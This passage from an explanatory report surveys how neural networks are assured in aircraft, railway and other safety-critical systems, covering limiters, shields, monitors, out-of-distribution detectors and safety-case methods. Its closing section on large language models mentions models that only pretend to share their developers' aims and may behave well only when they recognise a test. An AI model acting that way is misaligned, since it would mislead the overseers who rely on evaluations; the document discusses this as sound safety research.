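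4. If the command stays at the edge for a set time, the conventional control laws take over.

For pitch commands after a two-degree stabilator failure, the floating limiter's window setting was 52 degrees per second squared, its drift 60 per second and its waiting time 0.1 seconds. If the window extends 52 on each side of a zero command, a hardover can reach at most 58 before the network disengages. The fixed limit on command size would have allowed 300. In the simulated pitch hardover, the floating limiter held the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

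Larson and colleagues checked this by simulating a hardover at every half-second of each test manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They flew a test condition only if every part of the structure stayed within 80% of its design load, or if further analysis with recorded pilot inputs cleared the condition. In one case without the limiter, the load on the forward fuselage rose above 200% of its design load.

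The team had also tried to prove that the adaptive system was stable, but *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that the attempt "was not conclusive". Verification therefore relied on limiting what the network could send to the flight computers, an argument that doesn't depend on the number of weights. The first version had only 23 weights in three small networks (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*), but the limiter would treat a much larger network's commands in the same way.

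Burken and Larson report that the floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times. They do not give the causes, but Bosworth, writing while the team was still improving the network, says that very aggressive pilot inputs had caused every safety disconnection so far. If this remained true, the flights mostly showed how often the limiter raises false alarms, and the evidence that it stops a real hardover comes from simulation. That evidence is fairly good because the simulator closely reproduced the recorded flight responses.

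The limiter could make the network safe to fly with, but it could not make the network useful. Pilots used the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, to rate how well they could hold formation with a stuck stabilator. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report average ratings of 4 without the network, 5 with the first version and 3 with an improved one, but note that a firm conclusion would need more ratings.

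Some of the restrictions in the first version made the network perform worse. To stop it from reacting to small errors, its designers had set it to ignore any error up to 120% of the errors seen in a healthy aircraft. When one pilot's corrections set off a rolling oscillation, the roll errors stayed below that threshold, so the network did not correct them.

The backup controller is also weakest when the network is most needed. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes tests in which changes to the canards made the aircraft less stable. With the mildest change in the results table, the control loop without adaptation could have lost about 46% of its gain (the strength of its response) before becoming unstable, but with the most severe it could have lost only about 7%. If real damage were slightly worse, switching to the conventional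 controller might lose the aircraft.

### A shield and a certificate checker for trains

The German railway project KI-LOK examined a network that looks for signals in camera images as a train drives itself through a shunting yard. This is a harder case than the F-15's limiter, which did not have to interpret images. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) combined three forms of protection.

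The first is a formal model of the steering system, written in B, a mathematical language that railway engineers have used for decades. In earlier work, the researchers had proved that the steering is safe if the network detects every signal correctly. The second is a shield with a map of all the signals. It ignores detections where the map shows no signal, and stops the train if the network finds nothing where a signal should be. The third is a certificate checker. It uses conventional image processing to look for expected features, such as contours, in the part of the image where the network found a signal, and rejects the detection if it cannot confirm them.

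Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each combination, using the real network on images from videos of the track.

| Protection | Distance travelled | Runs without a dangerous situation | Correct detections used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% | none |
| Checker only | 221.2 | 63.2% | 2,335 |
| Shield only | 247.8 | 82.8% | 9,155 |
| Shield, with checker for all signals except stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% | 8,929 |
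| Shield, with checker for all signals | 216.8 | 63.0% | 2,094 |

The unprotected train hardly moved because its network reported a stop signal that was not there. The train was perfectly safe because it stopped before it reached any real stop signal, so a safety figure means little unless the developer also reports how much useful work the system does.

Adding the checker to the shield more than doubled the share of dangerous runs, from 17.2% to 37%. The checker rejected every false detection, but also many correct ones. The danger arises when the network correctly detects a signal that lets the train pass, and the signal then changes to stop. The shield no longer intervenes at that point, so if the checker rejects the new detection, the train can run past the stop signal. Exempting stop signals from the checker reduced the share of dangerous runs to 19.6%. With 500 runs, the remaining difference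 from 17.2% could be chance.

False alarms from the checker are dangerous here, because the train may not stop if the checker rejects a correct detection of a stop signal. An engineer can't call a checker conservative without working out what the system does after each rejection. The results also show that a proof may guarantee little when its assumption fails. The steering was provably safe with perfect detection, but with the real detector at least one run in six became dangerous whenever the train made any progress.

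These percentages do not predict accident rates on a real railway, because signals and other parts of the surroundings changed in a quarter of all simulation steps and the images came from a single track. Gruteser and colleagues conclude that the shield needs to protect better against missed signals before the error rates could satisfy a certification authority.

### Detecting other aircraft

The railway shield depends on a map, but no map shows where other aircraft will be. From 2020 to 2021, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company, studied a camera system for detecting nearby aircraft and drones. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes two uses, in which the system provides information either to a pilot or to an aircraft that flies itself.

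The design gives the network as little to do as possible. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, and the network marks possible aircraft in each tile. A conventional tracking program then links detections from successive images. It reports an aircraft only after confirming a track, and it can continue the track through a few images without a detection by extrapolating the aircraft's movement.

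The tracker removes isolated errors, but it cannot correct for the network missing a type of aircraft in every image. Cima and colleagues expect such persistent errors where training data are sparse or the task is harder, and want developers to test the network separately in those regions.

They also classify the effects of a system failure, which shows how useful a monitor is. In aviation, the relevant classes are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic.

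| Failure | Informing a pilot | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| System lost, monitor reports it, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| System lost, monitor reports it, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| System lost, no report, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| System lost, no report, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
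| Wrong information, detected | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong information, not detected | Major or hazardous | Catastrophic |

With a pilot on board, a perfect monitor would leave only minor failures, assuming the pilot keeps looking out as carefully as without the system. Braband and Schäbe similarly suggest that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it. But the person can also fail, and Ladkin mentions at least two fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver did not react.

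If there is no pilot, hazardous failures remain even with a perfect monitor, because a warning that the system has failed does not give the other aircraft's position.

### Why a monitor cannot always replace assurance of the network

The standard ASTM F3269 would let a developer use a component with little assurance of its own if a trusted monitor can switch to a trusted recovery function. Cima and colleagues raise objections to each part of this design. EASA does not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

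The monitor may need the same perception as the network. To detect that the network has missed an aircraft, it has to find that aircraft in the image independently. If a simpler program could do this reliably, the developer could use that program instead of the network. If the task requires an equally complex program, the monitor will be just as hard to assure as the network.

Another sensor can sometimes avoid the problem. Cima and colleagues cite a 2020 taxiing system in which a network follows the centreline. A monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far from the line, or if a conventional image-processing program clearly disagrees with the network. For detecting traffic, the obvious second channel is the existing collision-avoidance system, but it detects only aircraft that carry compatible equipment. The camera's main purpose is to find aircraft without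 that equipment, and the second channel cannot check the network's output for those.

A safe recovery function may not exist. Braking is a reasonable response for a taxiing aircraft, but stopping on a motorway or a runway can cause an accident, and an aircraft in the air cannot stop. Airlines and air traffic control may also not accept frequent unnecessary stops.

Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, the tracker and the detector of unfamiliar inputs together need a high assurance level, and that adding an outside monitor should not lower it. This seems right for detecting traffic, but too strict as a general rule. On the F-15, the limiter could recognise a dangerous command from the command alone, and a dose cap needs only a measured concentration. A monitor can stand in for assurance of the network when it can recognise danger independently of the network and has a safe response.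 The aircraft sign detector meets these conditions only partly. Braking is usually safe, and an airport map and satellite navigation could check the detector's output for permanent signs, but the map would not show a temporary sign.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Generalisation bounds and test results apply only to inputs like those in the sample. Cima and colleagues therefore regard an out-of-distribution detector, which detects unfamiliar inputs, as essential to any claim about the network's performance. They describe three kinds of detector.

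The simplest checks test measurable conditions. The traffic system may operate only from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset and at least 300 feet above the ground, so a clock and a height measurement are enough to check these limits. Such checks are reliable, but they cover only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

The second kind measures image quality, such as brightness and contrast. An image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours consists of 786,432 numbers, and a brightness check reduces them to one. If that number is outside its usual range, the image is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar image can also fall within that range. For example, an image that is half black and half white can have the same average brightness as a plain grey sky. Measuring each part of the image separately helps, because glare from the sun may affect only one corner. The check is less useful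 if software brightens dark images first, because they then pass even though brightening does not restore the missing detail.

The third kind is itself learned. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and tries to reconstruct the image from them. It does this well for images like those in its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. But its developer also chose its size by trial, and it may reconstruct some unfamiliar images well, so the original problem returns. The designers of the taxiing system included an autoencoder but did not treat it as a trusted component.

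A network's own confidence is not a safe substitute. Many classifiers give each answer a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are well calibrated, answers scored 0.7 are wrong 30% of the time. Cima and colleagues note that a 2005 study found neural networks well calibrated, but a 2017 study found that modern ones were not, partly because of their greater capacity. A developer who enlarges a network should therefore recheck its calibration. Rescaling the scores on validation data can correct them for familiar inputs, but gives no assurance for unfamiliar ones.

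Even a detector that sounds accurate can be hard to use. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 100,000 images, it would correctly flag 95, miss 5 and raise 4,995 false alarms. If the system analyses one image per second, that is about 180 false alarms an hour. Requiring several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm would reduce the number, unless something that persists, such as an unusual cloud, causes the false alarms.

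The 95% detection rate is also difficult to establish. By the rule of three, flagging all of 60 independent unfamiliar conditions would show that the detector misses at most 5%. But these conditions must represent the ones that will occur in service, and the developer needs the detector because nobody can list them all in advance. Tests with snow, smoke and a dirty lens show only that it recognises these three conditions. For anything else, the safety case needs a limit on harm that does not depend on recognising the input as unfamiliar.

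## Building and judging the safety case

A developer may now have a record of trained networks, test results, some proofs and a checker. To show an assessor how these justify approval, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and many other industries have since adopted them.

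### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

The dose cap for vancomycin is a small example of a safety case. The claim is that the drug's concentration never exceeds 40 milligrams per litre. The argument is that the current concentration plus the peak from the next dose stays within this limit, because software reduces any dose that would exceed it. The evidence is a proof that the software does this, or a set of tests. One assumption is that the patient's volume of distribution, V, is 50 litres. If V is actually 40 litres, the claim is false even though the evidence is correct.

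Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle at the top contains the main claim, or goal, and a parallelogram below it contains the strategy for splitting the goal into smaller claims. The splitting continues until each branch ends in a circle that refers to a piece of evidence. Rounded boxes give the context, such as the operating domain, and ovals contain assumptions and justifications. A diamond under a claim means the claim still lacks support. An assessor with little time should start with the ovals and diamonds.

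A tree also makes it easier to notice a missing argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI systems that links the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly to evidence, without explaining why that evidence would rule out such attacks.

### From Kurd and Kelly to AMLAS

In 2003 Kurd and Kelly proposed one of the first argument structures for networks, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*. Under the goal that a network is acceptably safe, they placed four criteria:

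- The network computes the target function, or a safe part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It produces no hazardous outputs.

They already listed structure and topology among the typical problems, because both affect how well a network generalises, but they offered no way to choose a size. They considered black-box testing insufficient for the first criterion and hoped for architectures in which each parameter has a describable function. No network of practical size has come close to this. The last criterion has proved more practical, since engineers can meet it by limiting the output, whatever the network's size.

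Later work paid little attention to size. *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler, Akram and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 43 papers and found ten recurring challenges and 54 methods. Size is not one of the challenges, but the methods include software that automatically changes the number of nodes in the hidden layers.

The best-known method today is the University of York's AMLAS, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It has six stages, each with a GSN pattern for the developer to fill in. The developer defines what the component must do for the system to be safe, turns this into measurable requirements, justifies the data, trains the network, verifies it on data the development team has not seen, and tests it in the complete system. Completing all six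 stages produces 34 documents and other items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking.

Choosing the network's size is part of the training stage, where the developer has to support three claims: that the type of model is appropriate, that its parameters are well tuned, and that the development process, including decisions about architecture, was sound. A log of the developer's decisions is the evidence for all three. In one sample entry, the developer adds a penalty on the number of neurons to get the simplest model that meets the requirements. The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), works through the example of a road sign detector, for which the developer chooses YOLO, a published object detector, because it has worked in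 autonomous driving before.

A log like this is evidence that the developer had reasons, but the reasons may still be bad. The damage from bad reasons is limited because the verification stage doesn't rely on the log. If the trained network meets its requirements on independent data, its size is adequate by definition, since at least one setting of the parameters (the installed one) keeps the error within the limit. A separate justification of size matters mainly for claims that go beyond the tests, such as claims about a retrained version.

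York has since extended the approach. SACE covers the whole autonomous system, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes it as the first detailed process for building such a safety case. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn from rewards. Two of the AMLAS stages are harder to separate in these systems, because the reward influences which situations the system explores and therefore what data it learns from.

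Under EASA's objective LM-01, which Werner and colleagues reproduce, aviation applicants should "describe" the model's architecture. Both LM-01 and the York methods leave the model's size to the developer's judgement.

### Architecture as a source of error

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, give size a more definite place. Their main claim is a limit on the probability of failure on demand, and they split a network's error into three parts:

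total error = estimation error + approximation error + Bayes error

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which can be above zero because, for example, people disagree about the label. The approximation error is the extra error of the best network with the chosen architecture, and the estimation error is the further error that results when training doesn't find that network. If the best possible classifier is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, the best network on 0.3% and the trained network on 1%, the approximation error is 0.2% and the estimation error is 0.7%. An inadequate network size increases the approximation error.

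Zhao and colleagues want developers to reduce both avoidable parts to zero if possible. The developer's work before release gives some initial confidence that the failure rate is low. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method described earlier for driverless cars, then uses failure-free operation to increase that confidence.

Tests measure only the total error. Nobody can observe the best network of a given architecture, so confidence that the approximation error is small remains a matter of judgement. The paper's worked example instead takes its initial confidence from formal verification. Suppose a network has one input, and proofs show that its answer stays the same within a certain distance of each labelled example. If these intervals cover 99% of the input range and all inputs are equally likely, the network is wrong at most 1% of the time. This assumes that the verifier has no bugs,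 that the network classifies the examples correctly and that every input within that distance of an example has the same true label. If the network had thousands of inputs, the verified regions would cover almost none of the input space.

### The argument for the collision-avoidance hybrid

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* contains a much more detailed argument, for the hybrid of networks and stored exceptions. The argument has 120 elements and follows ARP4754A, the aviation standard for developing whole systems. Its top claim is that the hybrid meets the standard's objectives, and Damour and colleagues set out three supporting claims in detail.

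| Claim | Reasoning and evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirements are right | The table's advice is the reference, so each part must reproduce it and the switch between them must work |
| The developer has found every situation where a network may be wrong, and the stored part of the table covers it | Verification of each box between grid points |
| The finished system suits its purpose | Authorities have accepted the table, and simulated encounters compare the hybrid with it |

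Their notation includes a "defeater", a stated reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence. They attach one to the last claim because agreement with a standardised table may not be enough to demonstrate conformity, and they use the simulations to address this concern.

None of these claims concerns the networks' size. The reported file sizes imply that the older Reluplex network left about 40,000 boxes on the list of exceptions, while each of two new designs left about 170. Changing the architecture therefore changed the memory requirement but not the safety argument.

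The weakest assumption is that the list needs to cover only one pair of speeds, 438 and 414 feet per second. The reasons given are that this pair is "most of the time" the worst case and that the advice is similar for slower aircraft, which is not enough to support a claim about every situation. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, turns the argument into reusable patterns based on the draft aviation standard, and warns that they may have to change once the standard is final.

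### An invented case: an obstacle detector at a level crossing

Most applications have no reference table. The following case is invented, including all its figures.

A camera with a neural network of 5 million parameters monitors a level crossing. When the barriers are down, the network and a radar with conventional software each check the track for obstacles. If either reports one, the signal stays at stop. Obstacles remain on the crossing about once in two years, and the system may miss at most 0.5% of them, which lies in the SIL 2 band. That limit is equivalent to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, which is also SIL 2 in the railway standards.

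*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), from the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that real railways do not yet use AI to detect obstacles on the track. It argues that the usual accuracy of 80% to 99% is too low to meet the hourly failure rates that SILs require. The comparison also depends on how often the system has to act. A network that missed 1% of obstacles would fail 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour at this crossing, but 4 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour where an obstacle appeared every day, which is too often even for SIL 1.

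Nine in ten obstacles are vehicles, which the radar detects well. The rest are people or small objects near the ground. The radar may not see these, so the argument relies on the network alone. The developer adds up the limits for vehicles, for people and small objects, and for the shared hardware:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.001 = 0.0049

| Claim | Support | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The radar misses at most 0.001 of vehicles | The radar's existing approval | Rests on the checker |
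| The network misses at most 0.03 of people and small objects | 100 staged trials without a miss | Rests on testing, with 95% confidence |
| Shared hardware fails on at most 0.001 of demands | Standard hardware analysis | Supported |
| The network is large enough | The same trials | Supported for this network only |
| One obstacle in ten is a person or small object | 20 of 200 recorded obstacles | Weak, because the sample is small |
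| The staged trials resemble real obstacles | Incident records and expert judgement | Partly supported |
| The system recognises conditions outside its operating domain | Tests with fog, snow and a dirty lens | Unsupported for any other condition |

The developer chose a size of 5 million parameters from a sweep of 80 networks, and has no proof that 2 million would be too few. The assessor can accept this, but must check the log to confirm that the developer chose the network before the trials. If the developer ran all 80 through the trials and kept the best, that network could have passed by luck.

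The case is feasible because SIL 2 sets a modest target and the network is responsible for only a tenth of the obstacles. If the same share of the target applied at SIL 4, the network would need at least 10,000 trials.

### After retraining with a larger network

Suppose the developer adds winter images and retrains with 20 million parameters.

| Evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and the limit of 0.005 | Still valid |
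| Radar approval and records of obstacles | Still valid |
| Development log | Add the new runs and the reason for the larger size |
| 100 staged trials | Repeat with fresh trials |
| False alarm rate | Measure again |
| Response time and memory | Measure again, because a larger network takes longer to run |
| Proofs about the network | Run the verifier again, which may no longer finish |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Check again, especially if it uses the network's own outputs |

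The trials would lose their value even if the size had stayed at 5 million. The larger size mainly adds the work on response time and proofs. Adequacy is a smaller concern, because a network with the same layout and extra nodes can reproduce the old one exactly. If the railway also wants to run trains in heavier snow than before, the operating domain changes, and the developer must plan new trials for it.

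### Questions for the assessor

An assessor can save time by first asking about the system's purpose and domain, because no evidence about the network can make up for a bad answer about either.

| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| 1. What harm can a wrong output do, and how often may it happen? | The target is an accuracy figure that nobody derived from a hazard |
| 2. Where may the system operate? | Anywhere, or only in conditions that the system cannot recognise |
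| 3. How do you know that an output is correct? | It matches the labels, and nobody has checked them |
| 4. How did you choose the size? | The log leaves out failed runs, or the final test data influenced the choice |
| 5. What limits the error on new inputs? | The training accuracy, or a bound too loose for the target |
| 6. Is the tested network the installed one? | It was compressed or retrained afterwards |
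| 7. What happens when the network is wrong? | The only checker fails under the same conditions, or no safe response exists |
| 8. Which fact would overturn the argument? | The developer has not looked for one |
| 9. What will you renew after a change? | Nothing, because the new version scores higher |

For question 4, "we do not know the smallest adequate size" is an acceptable answer unless a later claim depends on the size.

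### Confirmation bias and confidence

People who write a safety case usually want it approved, and may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people working on its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that confirm a decision already made.

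Feakins and colleagues see the same danger in safety cases for advanced AI. They report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the format harms clear thinking and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. They reply that building a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system is retired. Starting early helps because the developer can still change the design, but it does not remove the wish for approval. Defeaters help more if someone other than the author writes them. For the same reason, Paterson and colleagues want people outside the development team to gather the verification data with an "adversarial mindset".

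Even when a safety argument is honest, the assessor is unsure how much to believe it. Zhao and colleagues call this a fundamental problem for all decisions based on safety cases, whether people express their confidence in numbers or as low, medium or high.

In the level crossing example, the limit of 0.03 for the network holds with 95% confidence. If we treat the remaining 5% as the probability that the network misses everybody, as Braband and Schäbe do in their worst case, this adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and doubles the total to 0.0099. With about 230 trials instead of 100, the developer could raise the confidence to 99.9% and bring the total back to 0.005.

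It is more useful to calculate what happens if an assumption is wrong than to put a confidence figure on it. A confidence figure for whether staged obstacles resemble real ones would be little more than a guess, and more trials cannot settle the question. Calculation is also possible where records are few. Only 20 of the 200 recorded obstacles were people or small objects, so the true share could plausibly be 15%. The total would then be 0.0064, still within SIL 2 but above the crossing's own target. The developer can see from this that more records or further testing of the network are needed, without anyone having to agree on a probability.

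### Large general-purpose models

Large language models are much harder to assure. Paterson and colleagues note that AMLAS mainly covers traditional machine learning, not generative AI. Users can type anything, so there is no fixed operating domain, and nobody can write a complete specification of acceptable answers. The models have billions of parameters, a number developers choose largely to fit a computing budget, using scaling laws. An assessor working through the list above would withhold approval at question 2.

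Developers and government institutes therefore limit their safety cases to a few catastrophic outcomes instead of arguing for correctness in general. They can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as the UK AI Security Institute does in its safety case template for cyberattack risk. They can also argue that monitoring and restrictions would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm, and the institute has published a sketch of this kind too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that training a model through debates, in which another model points out its errors, can make it honest enough for research work that tolerates occasional mistakes.

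Feakins and colleagues object that most such work justifies a finished model at release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and not just because they did not crash in tests. The top claim in their own example safety case is that a system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. It divides the controls into those before, during and after release.

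OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) partly meets their objection. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

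Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a more developed argument about misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Three of its eight claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support the last one. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", one based on experience with earlier models and the other on Anthropic's alignment assessment. The other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely", based respectively on deliberate attempts to train misaligned models and a review of the actual training.

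Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not all fail together. The same is true of the six channels of the obstacle detector for trains. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, the assessments of both the current model and earlier ones could be misleading. Another is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Size therefore does matter to the safety case, because evidence from a smaller model may not carry over to a larger one.

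METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed parts of the report with different levels of access to Anthropic's data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also had extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they need the underlying data to find out what it leaves out.
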